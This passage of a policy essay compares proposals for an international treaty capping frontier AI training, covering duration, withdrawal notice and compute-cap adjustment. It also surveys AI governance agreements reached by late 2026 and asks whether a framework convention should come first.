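Finke therefore recommends a combination in which the limits last five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. In the ozone negotiations, the Vienna Convention came first and the limits followed, but Finke thinks AI advances too fast for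 that and the limits should come first.

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty began building one, a member could give notice and be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. It gives more protection to the country that leaves than to those that stay, which would have only four months to prepare for a rival's return to the race. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up.

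His proposal is more likely than the institute's to attract governments that fear being trapped, but it leaves the hardest question for later. Fixed terms and withdrawal both score low on accuracy, and the more accurate condition would require an organisation that does not exist yet and further agreement between the parties.

Finke's treaty ends by default if the parties have agreed on nothing after five years, so a state that wants the limits gone only has to refuse to compromise. Under the institute's draft, a council member can keep the limits in place by refusing to compromise.

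Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous and an even chance that research under the limit will settle whether it is. If the limit stays in place when the question is still open, the treaty is worth 57, as before. If the limit lapses, the treaty is worth about 24. At a 2 per cent chance of danger, the treaty that lapses is worth more, about 69 compared with 59. The two treaties are worth the same when the chance of danger is just below 4 per cent. A government that signs because it is seriously worried should therefore prefer limits that continue by default, if it can persuade others to accept them.

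A five-year treaty would also need a way to lower its compute cap, because gains in training efficiency would otherwise relax the limit without the parties' agreement. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained at the cap at the end of the term would match one trained with 243 times as much compute using today's methods.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the main agreements on advanced AI sets a binding limit on training.

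| Agreement | Who accepted it | Legal force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Binding on its parties once in force | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Non-binding | Requests for testing, common standards and work on a possible institution |
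| White House accord (September 2026) | AI companies and the US president | Voluntary | Commitments that companies are carrying out with safety teams and outside auditors |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Non-binding | Commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms |
| US–China talks (September and November 2026) | The two governments | No published treaty | A dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding on military decisions |

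The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's members, have ratified it. It imposes general duties but does not set a cap, and it exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A developer could therefore lose control of a model during training that the convention did not cover.

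In the Call, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds. The Call neither creates nor promises a treaty, and the United States and China are not among its signatories. Some press reports made it sound stronger than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as calling for "binding international government oversight", perhaps because the leaders also ask companies for "mandatory" testing before deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, more accurately reported a "possible" oversight body.

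The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), uses firmer language, and its signatories repeatedly "commit" themselves. Developers promise ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. But the Dutch government classifies the declaration as a diplomatic statement, and there is no penalty for breaking these promises. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

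The White House accord is between companies and their own government, so it gives other countries no rights. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord could improve safety considerably, but a future president could drop it without breaking a treaty.

The American and Chinese leaders also discussed "joint guardrails" in November, but Donald Trump gave no details. Voice of America reported that their understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Two months earlier, in his speech at the United Nations, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

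Talks on a binding agreement have gone further for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that a UN group of government experts is still discussing a legal instrument on these weapons. Such an agreement would restrict one military use of AI but not the training of frontier models.

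### Should a framework convention come first?

Singapore has suggested a route to something more binding. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider every option, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He did not present a draft. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also wanted an institution to set common technical standards, and that Turkey's president made a similar call for an international legal framework.

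The best argument for starting with a framework convention is that governments could negotiate one before they agree on how dangerous AI is or where to set a limit. It could establish the organisation, the inspections and the voting rules that a later limit would need. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the expected protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them, and specifying how to verify compliance. A convention could also offer poorer countries a share of AI's benefits, giving them a reason to join before anyone asks them to accept limits.

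Critics from both directions think this is the wrong place to start. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researchers who doubt that states can agree on any treaty soon and would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require licences for AI developers immediately and to halt the most dangerous work, such as building AI that improves itself. Domestic laws would not have to wait for a convention, but they would leave each country exposed to risks from developers elsewhere.

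The stronger objection to a framework convention is the time it takes to lead to limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafters warn that by then there could be dangerous models to control and more chips to find. Governments could spend years negotiating a convention, cite it as evidence of progress and still have no limit when they needed one.

In the earlier example of the value of an early start, which assumed a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, having limits ready in three years was worth 65 and having them ready in five was worth 51. Suppose direct negotiations would take three years, starting with a framework would take five, and failure by either route is worth −10. The framework is then the better choice only if it is at least about a quarter more likely to produce limits, for example if its chance is 50 per cent and that of direct talks is 40 per cent.

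That seems plausible while the American president rejects international governance of AI and nobody knows where to set a cap. It would be less plausible if the United States and China were ready to negotiate limits. Negotiators could also shorten the delay by drafting the first protocol alongside the convention, with a provisional cap and a majority vote to adjust it. The convention would still be useful if the protocol failed, and states that wanted limits could propose them without waiting for a second round of talks.
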